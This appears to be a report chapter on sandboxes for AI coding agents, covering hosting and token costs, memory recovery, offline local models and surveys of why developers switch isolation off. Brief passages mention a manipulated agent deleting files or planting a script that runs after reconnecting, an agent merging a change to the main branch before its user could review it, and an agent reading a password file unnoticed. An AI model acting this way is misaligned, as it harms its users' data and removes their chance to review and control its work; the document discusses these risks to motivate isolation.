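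Hourly rates don't include every charge. Cloudflare bills separately for the services that receive a sandbox's requests and manage each instance, and for logs if the customer turns them on. E2B's Pro plan costs $150 a month plus usage. E2B's price estimator gives $166 for 1,000 hours, so a Pro customer who runs that many hours in a month pays $316, nearly double the usage charge alone.

Minimum charges matter for short jobs. Anthropic's code execution tool runs commands in a container for programs that call its models directly. Each organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays $0.05 an hour for each container, with a minimum of five minutes, so a one-second calculation counts as five minutes.

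### Storage and traffic

Storing one environment is cheap, but storage can become expensive if old snapshots are left to accumulate. Vercel charges $0.08 per gigabyte per month for snapshots. The container images in Zheng and colleagues' tests averaged 3.5 GB, and a snapshot of that size would cost 28 cents a month. By default, Vercel deletes a snapshot 30 days after its last use.

If a company saves a new snapshot of that size every 30 minutes, as often as Ramp does, and leaves the default in place, it will have 1,440 snapshots after a month. If each counts at full size, they cost about $403 a month, although new sessions start only from the latest one. Keeping just the last two would cost 56 cents a month.

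Network traffic hardly affects the price of a bug fix. Vercel doesn't charge for downloads, so cloning the repository and installing packages add no traffic charges. Its enterprise customers pay $0.15 per gigabyte a sandbox sends out, and the agent's changes are usually a few kilobytes. An agent that runs a web application on a public port can cost more, because Vercel then counts traffic in both directions.

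### What one developer spends in a year

For example, a developer who uses Managed Agents for three active hours a day would pay $0.24 a day, or about $53 over 220 working days. Ten agents working in parallel for the same hours would cost $528 over those 220 days.

At $100 an hour, $0.24 buys less than nine seconds of a developer's time. Reading two permission prompts at five seconds each takes ten seconds, so the sandbox pays for itself if it removes two prompts a day, before counting any harm it prevents.

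The same 660 hours on the two-vCPU machine in the table would cost about $73 at Vercel and $109 at E2B. E2B's Pro plan would add $1,800 a year, which makes sense for a team but not for one person. Depot's $20 monthly plan includes 2,000 minutes on two vCPUs. This developer would need 3,300 and pay about $334 a year. Prices differ by a factor of six, but even the highest usage charge equals only a few hours of the developer's pay.

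Tokens usually cost far more than the session fee. Anthropic's price page gives the example of an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The total is $0.705, and the session fee makes up 11% of it. If most of the input comes from Anthropic's cache of earlier computation, cheaper tokens reduce the total to $0.525, and the fee's share rises to 15%.

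That example probably overstates the sandbox's share of the cost. The harness resends the whole prompt with every model call, so 50,000 input tokens is very little for an hour of coding. Suppose the agent makes 100 calls in an hour and its prompt grows by 1,000 tokens each time, half of them written by the model. The model processes about five million input tokens, nearly all from the cache. At Opus 5's list prices the tokens cost about $4.35, and the $0.08 fee is less than 2% of the bill.

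Hosting makes up a larger share of the total with a cheaper model or a larger machine. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same tokens cost $0.87 and the fee is about 8% of the total. With Opus 5 on a four-vCPU Depot machine, which costs $0.72 an hour, hosting is about 14%. These figures are calculated from price lists, not customers' bills, so the usual share remains uncertain.

Isolation can also change the token bill. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and each new request that reuses the prompt renews it. If an Opus 5 session with a 100,000-token prompt sits idle for longer than five minutes, reprocessing the prompt costs 62.5 cents, compared with 5 cents to read it from the cache. The difference would pay for seven hours of Managed Agents, so leaving a permission prompt unanswered over a coffee break can cost more than two days of sandbox hosting at three hours a day. Anthropic also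 sells a one-hour cache, which costs more to fill, but changing the sandbox settings can still cause the same loss.

### When the sandbox stops being cheap

Depot's largest listed machine, with 64 vCPUs, costs $11.52 an hour. Running it three hours a day for one agent costs about $7,600 a year. Few bug fixes need such a machine, but a large C++ project might, and a developer who picks it once may leave it as the default.

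Graphics processors are expensive even in ordinary use. Daytona, another sandbox host, charges $3.95 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip for running and training large models. Using one for the same three hours a day would cost about $2,600 a year, roughly 50 times the Managed Agents fee. A smaller RTX 4090 costs $0.99 an hour, or about $650 a year.

Idle time can cost more than working time. If the developer never pauses the two-vCPU E2B sandbox, it runs for 8,760 hours a year and costs about $1,450 instead of $109. An H100 left on all year would cost $34,600.

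Heavy test suites remove the benefit of active billing. A Vercel sandbox with eight vCPUs and 16 GB costs 44 cents an hour when the processors are busy 10% of the time and $1.36 when they work constantly. Ten agents running tests nonstop for three hours a day would cost about $9,000 a year on Vercel, or about $4,400 for the same machines at E2B's rates.

Spending limits and automatic shutdown suit these cases better than giving up isolation. Vercel and E2B let customers set a spending limit, and Depot lets them cap usage. Moving the work to laptops would avoid the charge for processors, but the laptops would need to be powerful enough to run the same builds.

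### The memory that waiting agents hold

At Vercel's prices, memory is the largest part of a typical session's cost. A microVM takes physical memory from its host as programs need it, but often doesn't return it when they finish. After a test run that needed several gigabytes, the microVM may still hold much of that memory while the agent waits for the model.

Wu and colleagues built Tide to recover this memory. A host can already move rarely used memory to disk, but it has no way to distinguish memory the harness will need again from memory left by a finished test run, so it may spend time saving data that will never be read again. The host can also shrink the whole virtual machine, but a size that fits a waiting harness may be too small for the next test, which then stalls or fails.

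A finished tool's memory also shares two-megabyte blocks with the harness's memory. The host can free part of a block only by splitting it, which slows the programs still using the rest.

Tide creates one region of memory for the harness and a separate region for each substantial tool call. A small helper program sends requests to the model and starts the tools for the harness, so it can detect when each one begins and ends. When all of a tool's processes have exited, the helper signals the host to discard the tool's region.

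When the harness is waiting, the helper can suspend it and have the host move its memory to disk. The helper first checks that no sub-agent in the same harness is still working, and waits briefly so that quick replies don't trigger needless copying. Once the model finishes reasoning, the helper has the host restore the memory before the harness needs it. Quick commands such as listing a folder skip the separate region, because creating one would take more work than it saved.

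In replays of recorded runs of six command-line tasks per coding agent, Tide reduced the total memory held over time by 45% for OpenCode, 41% for OpenClaude and 34% for Codex. The harness took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively, mainly because it had to read memory back from disk.

The percentages leave out the memory already in use when each replay began, so the saving for a whole virtual machine would be smaller. The six tasks, which included scheduling, merging tables and recovering a log, used tools that need little memory, so most of the saving probably came from moving the idle harness to disk. A compiler that briefly needs several gigabytes would be a better test of how much memory Tide recovers when tools finish.

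Hosting companies would benefit from Tide first, because customers would still pay for the memory they reserve. If Vercel cut its memory price by 40%, the 11-cent hour would cost about 7.7 cents. Tide also requires changes to the virtual machine's kernel, the hypervisor and the harness. An alternative is to keep the harness outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents, so that the harness takes up no memory in the container.

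Cheng and colleagues measured much smaller sandboxes, Docker containers that each used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak. On a server with 2 TB of memory, 64 containers used 13 GB and 512 used 100 GB, or 5%.

These were not coding tasks, so the figures are close to a minimum for coding. The agent fixing the login test may start a database, a web server and a browser in the same sandbox. Even so, the gap between 200 MB and the 16 GB that Claude Code on the web provides suggests that many customers could rent less memory than the default. With less memory, however, a test might fail because memory ran out, and the agent might use tokens looking for a bug in the code.

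Cheng and colleagues also reduced storage by using a single 1.1 GB image for all tasks and letting models install whatever else each task required as they worked. Collections of coding tasks usually have a separate image for each task or project. The images for SWE-bench Verified take up 257 GB, and those for SWE-Gym take up 6 TB. At Vercel's snapshot price, storing 6 TB would cost $480 a month, while storing the shared image would cost 9 cents.

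A company would save far less, because it doesn't have thousands of unrelated projects. A shared image also reduces storage but adds work to each session, since every agent has to install its own packages. If several developers work on one repository every day, a prepared snapshot at 28 cents a month is better value.

### Building and maintaining the environment

Preparing an environment can cost more than running it for years. At $100 an hour, one week of an engineer's time costs $4,000. That would buy 50,000 hours of Managed Agents, or about 75 years of use by the developer in the example.

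A week may be optimistic for a company that builds its own service. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* quotes customers who say such infrastructure would have taken weeks or months to set up. One says Managed Agents let it build a first integration in weeks instead of months. However, Anthropic chose the quotations to sell the product. The customers were also building agents for their own users, which is harder than preparing one repository for a coding agent.

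The image needs upkeep after the first version, because dependencies change, security updates arrive, and a test that passed in last month's image may fail today. Refreshing the image also uses machine time. If a company refreshed it every 30 minutes and each run kept a four-vCPU Vercel sandbox fully busy for ten minutes, the company would spend about $2,000 a year per repository. Refreshing nightly would cost about $40 a year, but agents would start the day's last sessions from code that was many hours old.

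Hosting companies offer to take over part of this work. Stolarz (2026), who works for Depot, announced in *Now available* that the company would supply the machines for Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents and Cognition's Devin, leaving customers with "no VM to keep warm, and no runner image to patch". Each session gets four vCPUs and 16 GB by default. Somebody at the customer still has to know which database the login test needs.

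A company can also run the sandboxes itself on rented servers. Turing's *Cost model*, which covers the AI company's own sandbox platform, gives a cost of about $0.056 an hour for one vCPU, 2 GiB of memory and 10 GiB of disk. A 36-second test run, with the image already stored on the machine, cost $0.00056, or about 1,800 runs per dollar.

Turing acknowledges that its platform has a higher fixed cost than hosts such as E2B and Daytona, so it is cheaper only at high volume. E2B charges about $0.083 an hour for the same processor and memory, 2.7 cents more than Turing's platform costs. If the platform needs one day of an engineer's time each month, at $800, and replaces a $150 E2B Pro plan, the company would have to run about 24,000 sandbox-hours a month to break even. At 55 hours per agent, that is more than 400 agents.

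For most teams, then, a lower hourly rate is a poor reason to host their own sandboxes, and network access and compliance rules are better ones.

### What a local sandbox costs

Running a sandbox on a laptop the developer already owns adds no hourly charge, but it uses some of the laptop's memory. Process rules use almost none. A container like those of Cheng and colleagues would use about 1% of a 16 GB laptop's memory at its peak. A microVM with 4 GB, the amount Vercel allocates by default, could use a quarter. Three of them could leave 4 GB for the editor, browser and everything else.

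If a developer has to buy a laptop with more memory to run local sandboxes, the saving over hosting can disappear. If the extra memory costs $400 and the laptop lasts three years, that adds about $133 a year, two and a half times the $53 for Managed Agents. A developer who already has enough memory pays nothing extra.

Electricity matters less. If the agent's builds and tests draw an extra 30 watts for three hours a day and a kilowatt-hour costs $0.20, the power costs about 2 cents a day. The developer is more likely to notice the shorter battery life on a train. An agent running the same tests on the laptop without a sandbox would still use much of this power.

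Support is probably the largest expense of running sandboxes locally. Two hours a year lost to a broken sandbox cost $200 per developer, nearly four times the hosting fee in the example. A company with 200 developers would lose $40,000 a year. One faulty update can affect all of their laptops, which may have different operating systems and security software, whereas a team can repair a shared remote image once. Remote environments also have failures that only their users discover, such as a missing password or a database they can't reach, so a fair comparison counts the hours each approach takes.

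## What works without a network connection

A developer on a plane with no Wi-Fi can still edit code, run most tests and commit to Git. A coding agent may not be able to help, because it depends on a model, a machine to run its commands, and services such as GitHub and the package registries that supply a project's libraries. Any of these may require a network connection.

The agent needs the model at every step and the machine at every tool call. It needs outside services mainly at the beginning and end of a session, to clone the code, install packages and push the result, so it can often work for an hour while GitHub is down.

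In the table, the remote environment contains the harness as well as the commands, and the outage affects only the model provider.

| Arrangement | No connection at the laptop | Slow connection | Model provider outage | Laptop closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote environment | A task already under way continues, but the developer can't see or direct it | The agent works at full speed; messages and previews arrive late | The agent stops; its files remain | The agent continues |
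| Local sandbox, hosted model | The agent stops; the editor, local tests and Git commits still work | The agent works, with slower replies and downloads | The agent stops unless the developer can switch providers | The agent stops |
| Local sandbox, local model | The agent works with whatever is on the disk | The agent works; only downloads are slow | The agent works | The agent stops |

A coding agent that runs in a local sandbox but uses a hosted model doesn't work offline. Codex can run commands under Seatbelt rules on the laptop, but it needs OpenAI's servers to generate the next command. Because the hosted model already rules out offline agent work, such work is a weak argument for choosing a local sandbox over a remote one. A local sandbox does leave the agent's unfinished changes on the laptop, so the developer can continue by hand without a connection.

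A remote environment adds a second point of failure, because the virtual machine and the model are separate services. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, then over 1,760 working hours a year the model would be unavailable for about 9 hours, and at least one of the two services would be unavailable for about 18 hours.

The laptop's own connection can matter much more for a developer who travels. An hour a day on a train without a signal adds up to 220 hours over the same working year. A remote agent can work during that time if the developer gives it a task before boarding.

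This advantage disappears if the harness stays on the laptop and only the commands run remotely. The laptop then has to stay awake and connected to both the model and the sandbox. A slow connection also causes more delay, because the harness uploads its growing prompt from the laptop with every model call.

### When a service fails

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. A local sandbox would not have helped anyone whose agent used OpenAI's models. A developer with an account at another provider could have switched to that provider if the harness supported both.

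Code hosts can fail for longer. In October 2018, a 43-second break in a network link left GitHub degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. For most of that time it could not send webhooks, the messages that alert other services to events such as a new pull request. A hosted agent that waits for these messages before responding to a reviewer could not have responded. Both incidents predate today's hosted coding agents, so they show how long an outage can last but not how often one interrupts an agent now.

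How much a code-host outage disrupts agents depends on how their environment starts. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, a blog post in favour of remote agents, describes microVMs that clone every relevant repository and set up the dependencies for each new session. This gives each agent a clean machine, but an outage at the code host or a package registry can stop new sessions from starting. Starting from a snapshot with the packages installed removes the need for the registry. An agent in a local sandbox already has the code and can commit its work for the developer to push later.

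### An agent that keeps working at home

A remote environment can run on a developer's own computer at home instead of in a data centre. In *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, the programmer Domenic Denicola (2026) describes running Claude Code and Codex in a Linux virtual machine on a desktop computer that he leaves on at home. He wanted work to continue when he closed his laptop, and to switch computers without losing the agent's session, uncommitted edits or files that Git ignores, all of which stay in the virtual machine.

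Denicola connects to it through Tailscale, which joins his devices into a private network. From a café, he can log in to the virtual machine by name or open a test version of a website that an agent is building. The ChatGPT desktop app displays the session on his laptop, while the agent and code stay at home.

He can also direct an agent from his phone. In one example, he notices a bug in a live website while showing it to someone at a party. On the train home, he asks an agent to fix it, and the agent sends him a link to a preview. He checks the preview, skims the changes and merges them, and the fix is usually live before he reaches his station. The agent can keep working if the phone loses its signal in a tunnel.

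The software that displays the session also has to handle dropped connections. Denicola first used Claude Code over an ordinary remote login with tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running after the user disconnects. This worked, but he found it clumsy. He reports that the ChatGPT app handles disconnections well, but that remote sessions started from Claude's desktop app fail when he closes it. This is one user's experience in July 2026, and either company may have changed its app since.

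Denicola once returned to the app to find that an agent had taken his words literally and merged a change into the main branch before he could review it.

His set-up still depends on hosted models, so a broadband failure at home stops the agents wherever he is. A power cut does the same. He pushes commits to GitHub early and often, which protects the code if the virtual machine is lost, but he has no equivalent backup for the session histories. Unlike a rented environment, his set-up has no hourly fees and keeps the working copy on his own hardware, but he has to maintain it himself.

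### Coding models that fit on a laptop

To work offline, an agent needs a model on the same computer or local network. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, released such a system for its coding agent, Junie, in August 2026. According to JetBrains' *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac*, the agent works the same way on a plane as at a desk once it has downloaded about 20 GB.

The model is Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 54 GB. JetBrains uses a quantized (compressed) version that stores most of them in 4 bits each, which reduces the main model to about 15 GB on a Mac. The computer also needs memory for the agent's context, the operating system and the developer's other programs.

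At launch, JetBrains required a Mac with an M5 chip and 64 GB of memory, and conceded that this excluded many readers. By 24 November, its *Junie Local* documentation listed a lower minimum of an M4 with 48 GB, or a Windows 11 computer with an Nvidia RTX graphics card that has at least 16 GB of its own memory. The product page lists higher figures, an M5 with 64 GB or a card with 24 GB, so a developer buying a machine for this purpose would be wise to exceed the documented minimum.

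The software company Quesma tested Qwen3.6 on an M5 Max laptop and estimated that a 4-bit version would run on a device with 32 GB of memory. That version takes nearly 18 GB, so a 4 GB microVM would leave about 10 GB for everything else, including the agent's context.

Running a coding agent on a laptop is also slow, because the agent reads far more than it writes and a laptop processes that input slowly. JetBrains' *How We Optimized the Qwen 3.6 Model for Our Junie Agent* (2026) puts the initial reading speed at about 650 tokens a second on an M5 and 3,700 on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card. If fixing the login test meant reading 20,000 tokens of code, the M5 would need about 31 seconds and the RTX 5090 about five. JetBrains raised the M5's speed by roughly 40% by doing some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the wait to about 22 seconds.

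JetBrains made other compromises to save time. Junie keeps files from earlier tasks in its context so that the model doesn't have to read them again. JetBrains also turned off the model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, and found little loss of quality. It stopped Junie from running several agents at once, because they would only queue for the same chip. Long runs drain the battery, so the *Junie Local* product page advises staying plugged in, which isn't always possible on a plane.

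Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B is the same size as Qwen3.6 but much better at coding. However, JetBrains found that it needed reasoning to work reliably and could otherwise get stuck repeating the same tool call. With reasoning on, it generated about five times as many tokens and took about four times as long on a Mac. JetBrains later averaged the parameters of the two models and reports that the blend completes more tasks than Qwen3.6 and writes 71% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8.

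A developer running a local model offline still needs a sandbox, especially since Claude Code's classifier for catching dangerous actions doesn't work without a connection. A manipulated agent can't send files out while the laptop is offline, but it can delete them or plant a script that runs after the laptop reconnects.

The sandbox may also block the agent's access to the model. Junie connects to its model at a local address on the laptop, so a developer who ran Junie inside a microVM would have to open a route to the host, as they would for a local database.

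### How far local models trail hosted ones

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close to the best hosted ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had lagged by an average of four months since January. But most of these models are far too large for a laptop. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, which would take up about 850 GB even at 4 bits each.

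Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag 6 to 12 months behind the best models. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) independently compares models on 500 real software problems, using the same simple harness for each model below. The table also groups the problems by how long they would take a person.

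| Model | Where it can run | All problems | Under 15 minutes | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's service and its cloud partners | 97.0% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Large servers | 96.4% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A powerful laptop, slowly | 86.0% | 90% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | A powerful laptop | 70.0% | 81% | 33% |

The large open model nearly matches Opus 5, while the two laptop-sized models are 11 and 27 points behind. The smaller models fall further behind on longer problems, although the longest group shown had only 42. Vals AI no longer runs this test on new models because the top scores are so close to the maximum, which also means the test may understate the gap on harder work.

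These results, too, probably overstate how well the models perform on a laptop. Vals AI ran its tests in the cloud with each provider's default settings, whereas JetBrains compresses the model and turns off reasoning. In JetBrains' private test, its local version of Qwen3.6 scored 29.5, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29 and below GPT-5 at 33. Those hosted models came out in August and September 2025, so Junie Local launched with a model roughly a year behind the frontier.

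JetBrains claims that most developers would notice the difference in complex design decisions but not in everyday work. The Vals AI figures cast doubt on the claim about everyday work. Even on the shortest problems, Qwen3.6 failed about one in five, compared with one in fifty for Opus 5.

Qwen3.8 narrows the gap, at least for developers who can wait. Qwen reports that it scored 42.2% on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding test, against 13.3% for Qwen3.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 73.0%, compared with 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. All these figures come from Qwen itself, and they don't include the newest hosted models.

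The small model can look even closer on broader measures. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it was only one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model more than 60 times its size. That index combines many kinds of task, so the Vals AI gap of about ten points is a better guide to coding. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists a score of 20 on the current version of the index, which isn't comparable with the earlier 52. It also lists an average of 28.8 minutes per task on hosted hardware, and the model would be slower on a laptop.

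### Preparing to work offline

A local model can't replace a missing package. Before going offline, the developer needs everything that the agent and the tests would normally download:

- The model, the harness and the sandbox's own files. The simplest of Prime Radiant's sandboxes, for example, downloads a copy of Linux when the developer starts it with the command in Willison's instructions.
- The container images for databases and other services. For the login test, that might mean PostgreSQL and a browser.
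- The project's packages, in a cache or folder that the package manager can use without the registry. The sandbox has to be able to read it, and compiled packages have to match the sandbox's operating system. A package built for macOS often won't run in a Linux microVM.
- Documentation for the main libraries, preferably as text that the agent can search. A small model is more likely to need it, since it may remember less about an unfamiliar library.
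- The latest code and any other repositories the project depends on.

The simplest way to check what works offline is to turn off the Wi-Fi before a trip, create a fresh sandbox and ask the agent to run the tests. Reusing an old sandbox could hide a missing download. Some work will still be impossible offline, such as testing against a payment company's servers, unless the developer has a local substitute.

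An agent can also waste time trying to fix failures caused by the missing connection. If a test fails because it can't reach a website, a model may treat the failure as a bug and start changing the code. The developer can reduce this risk by stating in the instructions that the machine is offline and listing the tests that are expected to fail.

### Sites with no outside network

Some defence, industrial and research sites keep their computers permanently disconnected from the internet. An agent can work there if administrators install a model on an internal server, keep the code on an internal Git host, and copy approved packages and container images to internal registries. Updates arrive on checked storage devices or through a tightly controlled transfer system.

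The harness then sends its prompts to the internal model server instead of to Anthropic or OpenAI. Qwen explains how to run its model behind an OpenAI-compatible API, which many harnesses already support. Anthropic's self-hosted environments don't suit a disconnected site because they still need Anthropic's servers.

With enough graphics processors, such a site can run a large open model that trails the frontier by months, instead of a laptop-sized model that trails it by a year. The hardware is expensive. Holding DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters alone, at 4 bits each, would take at least eleven 80 GB H100s. Any time the site spends approving a new model adds to its lag behind the frontier.

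Each agent still needs a sandbox that limits its access to the site's own network, where it could damage a shared database.

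## Why developers avoid or switch off isolation

Some sandboxes add little delay and cost almost nothing, but many developers still work without one. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out why. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

### What the survey found

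The table gives the reasons people chose. They could pick more than one, so the numbers overlap.

| Group | Answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former users (33) | Ports, local addresses or networking are hard to get working | 8 |
| Current and former users (33) | Had to set everything up again, such as the shell, tools and logins | 8 |
| Current and former users (33) | Sharing files with the host is hard or slow | 7 |
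| Current and former users (33) | Managing several sandboxes is confusing | 5 |
| Current and former users (33) | Installation is too hard | 5 |
| Current and former users (33) | It is slow, or slows down the computer | 4 |
| Current and former users (33) | It crashes or breaks | 3 |
| Current and former users (33) | It runs a different operating system from the host | 3 |
| Current and former users (33) | Usual tools don't work inside it | 2 |
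| Current users only (26) | No significant difficulties | 9 |
| Former users only (7) | The security benefit was not worth the effort | 6 |
| Never used one (35) | Never considered it | 21 |
| Never used one (35) | Not aware of any good options | 11 |
| Never used one (35) | The security benefit does not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| Never used one (35) | The agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 |
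| Never used one (35) | Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Only four of the 33 people with experience of sandboxing complained about speed, half as many as complained about networking or about setting everything up again. The current users mostly ran Docker Sandboxes, full virtual machines or Nono, a tool based on process rules, so their answers provide little evidence about delays in remote environments. For sandboxes like these, the main problem seems to be the time developers spend on networking and setup, rather than slow performance.

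Most people who had never used a sandbox (60%) said they had never considered one. They hadn't weighed the effort against the benefit, so they weren't resisting sandboxes and might accept one that was already on. Nine of the people who had never used a sandbox (25.7%) thought it wasn't worth the effort, and six of the seven who had stopped using one had also formed a view. Together, these 15 people are about a third of the 42 without a sandbox.

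Many developers are also new to agents. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed 203 developers, cite two Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller. Someone who started a few months ago may have kept the tool's default settings.

Prasakis counts the seven people who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox among those who had never used a sandbox, but some may have been using one without thinking of it that way. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but developers have to turn on the one in Claude Code, which 87% of the agent users had. If all seven had a working sandbox, the share of current sandbox users would be 49% instead of 38%.

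The sample was also small and informal. Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in security, and he expects real adoption to be well below 38%. Even a random sample of 68 people would leave a margin of error from about 27% to 50%. He also wrote the list of possible answers, which can steer people towards problems he already had in mind. The survey can help identify what kinds of things go wrong, but it can't establish how many developers use a sandbox.

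### A limited budget for security

Researchers were studying why people bypass security measures long before coding agents existed. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) surveyed and interviewed employees about how they handled passwords. Employees wrote passwords down or shared them when the rules demanded more than they could remember or clashed with how their teams worked. They also knew little about the threats the rules addressed. Adams and Sasse concluded that badly designed and poorly communicated security caused much of the behaviour that security departments blamed on carelessness.

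Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and argued in *The Compliance Budget* that employees weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefit to themselves and the company. Employees will accept some effort that doesn't benefit them, but only up to a limit, which is their compliance budget. Every rule uses some of this budget, and once it runs out, people start to skip rules they would have followed if there were no others.

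A sandbox comes on top of everything else the company asks of a developer, such as extra login steps, security training and code scans. A developer who spent half an hour that morning getting into the company network may have little patience for a sandbox that won't start.

For example, the login test from earlier sections needs a database on the developer's laptop, which the agent can't connect to from inside a local microVM. The agent may first treat the failure as a bug in the code and start making changes. After 20 minutes, the developer works out that the database is fine and the sandbox is blocking the connection.

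The developer can now open a route to that one database, let that one test run outside the sandbox, or stop using the sandbox. The first two options take some reading, and the developer may need another fix tomorrow for a different service. Giving up the sandbox removes the most protection, but it takes seconds and prevents every future problem of this kind.

Developers and their companies can disagree about whether a sandbox is worth it, because an accident can do the company much more harm. Suppose sandbox problems take a developer an hour a month, or 12 hours a year, and an accident without a sandbox would take the developer two working days (16 hours) to clean up. Even if the sandbox prevents every such accident, it saves the developer time only if the chance of one is above 75% a year. If the same accident would cost the company $200,000 in lost data and repairs, and the developer's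 time costs $100 an hour, the sandbox is worth it to the company once the chance is above 0.6%. At a risk of 5% a year, a developer may be right that turning the sandbox off saves them time, even though it is a bad choice for the company.

Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%) or running unsafe commands (62%). Yet the researchers found no significant link in 80 comparisons between a concern and a safeguard. Inconvenience may help explain this, since warnings may make a sandbox seem more useful but don't make it easier to reach a database from inside one. The survey can't test that explanation because it recorded developers' concerns and safeguards at a single point in time.

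### What developers do instead

Developers who find the controls too much trouble commonly turn on bypass mode, grant broad, lasting permissions, or switch to a tool their company hasn't approved.

12 Grams of Carbon describes how its author came to start Claude Code in bypass mode by default. The author knew this was a bad idea but couldn't stand approving something every 30 seconds, and now worries that Claude will one day delete everything on the computer. The author argues that an agent can be any two of easy, powerful and secure, but not all three, and estimates that building an isolated service takes a month.

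A month seems too long an estimate for isolation in general. The same post recommends Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which takes one command to turn on, but dismisses it as one of several "bandaids". The author's company sells remote agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that local agents can't be made safe. The account is more convincing as evidence of motive. The author was trying to avoid the prompts, and the lack of isolation was a side effect.

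Bypass mode and isolation are separate choices in principle. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026), titled after developers' nickname for bypass mode, lists versions of it in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Codex has one setting that removes the prompts and another that also removes the sandbox. Docker argues that the danger depends on where the agent runs, and that bypass mode is reasonable inside an isolated, disposable environment with no real credentials. Docker uses the same argument to sell its sandboxes, but Willison works in much the same way. A count of developers using bypass mode would therefore include some of the best protected as well as some of the least protected.

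Lasting permissions build up more gradually. When a developer keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule so it won't have to ask again. The rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation, so a developer tired of approving one script may end up allowing every script in that language.

The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 of the project files where Claude Code stores these rules, all from public GitHub repositories.

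| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Use `find`, a search tool that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address using `curl` | 21.3% |
| Push code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program with Node.js | 14.4% |
| Open a new shell and run anything | 2.6% |

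Permission rules can allow more than they appear to. A developer might forbid the agent to delete files but allow it to run any Python program, even though a Python program can delete files too. `find` can also delete files, but it looks harmless because people mostly use it for searching.

These figures probably overstate how permissive the average developer is. Developers normally keep this file out of shared repositories, so the ones who published it may be less careful, or may be working on small personal projects where little is at stake. UpGuard sometimes refers to files as users, although one person can have files in several projects. The files don't show whether the agent was in a sandbox or a container. If Claude Code's sandbox was on, shell commands could only delete files in the folders the sandbox let them change, even under a rule that allowed deletion without asking.

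### How common these habits are

New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic published the data in February 2026, before it released auto mode, so the classifier wasn't checking those actions. This is the closest available figure to the share of developers who use bypass mode without a sandbox, but it counts sessions rather than developers and doesn't separate sandboxed sessions from the rest.

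In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% wanted the agent to ask every time. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 93% approval rate unless most requests are harmless.

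Wu and colleagues found that 53% of developers restricted what their agent could access. This is the highest figure of its kind, but a restriction could be anything from a microVM to a line in a settings file that blocks one folder. The figure is consistent with the 38% in the SideKernel survey, because many people who restrict access wouldn't say they use a sandbox.

Some developers have a better reason to work without a sandbox, because they rely on their own supervision. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99. These developers planned the work before the agent began, checked what it produced, and enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control. For developers who work this way, a sandbox takes the same effort but adds less protection.

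The study is from the second half of 2025, and only about 6% of the people invited responded. Agents now work for longer without help, which makes close supervision harder. Wu and colleagues found that people who review code carefully don't necessarily approve actions carefully.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents in larger public repositories in July and August 2026, and 54.5% had no human reviewer on GitHub. Some developers may have read the changes before merging them without recording a review. But even a thorough review of the final code wouldn't reveal that the agent had read a password file while working.

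### Objections to remote environments

Developers have to adjust more to a remote environment than to a local sandbox, because the work moves to another machine. If they strongly disliked this, agents that run only in the cloud should be much less popular than agents that can run on a laptop.

Pull request counts fit that prediction but don't prove it. In one week of 2026, Amplifying counted about 514,000 public pull requests marked as the work of Claude Code, 172,000 from Codex and 89,000 from Cursor's agents. Google's Jules, GitHub's Copilot agent and Cognition's Devin, which run in the cloud, together produced about 45,000, or 5% of the total for all six.

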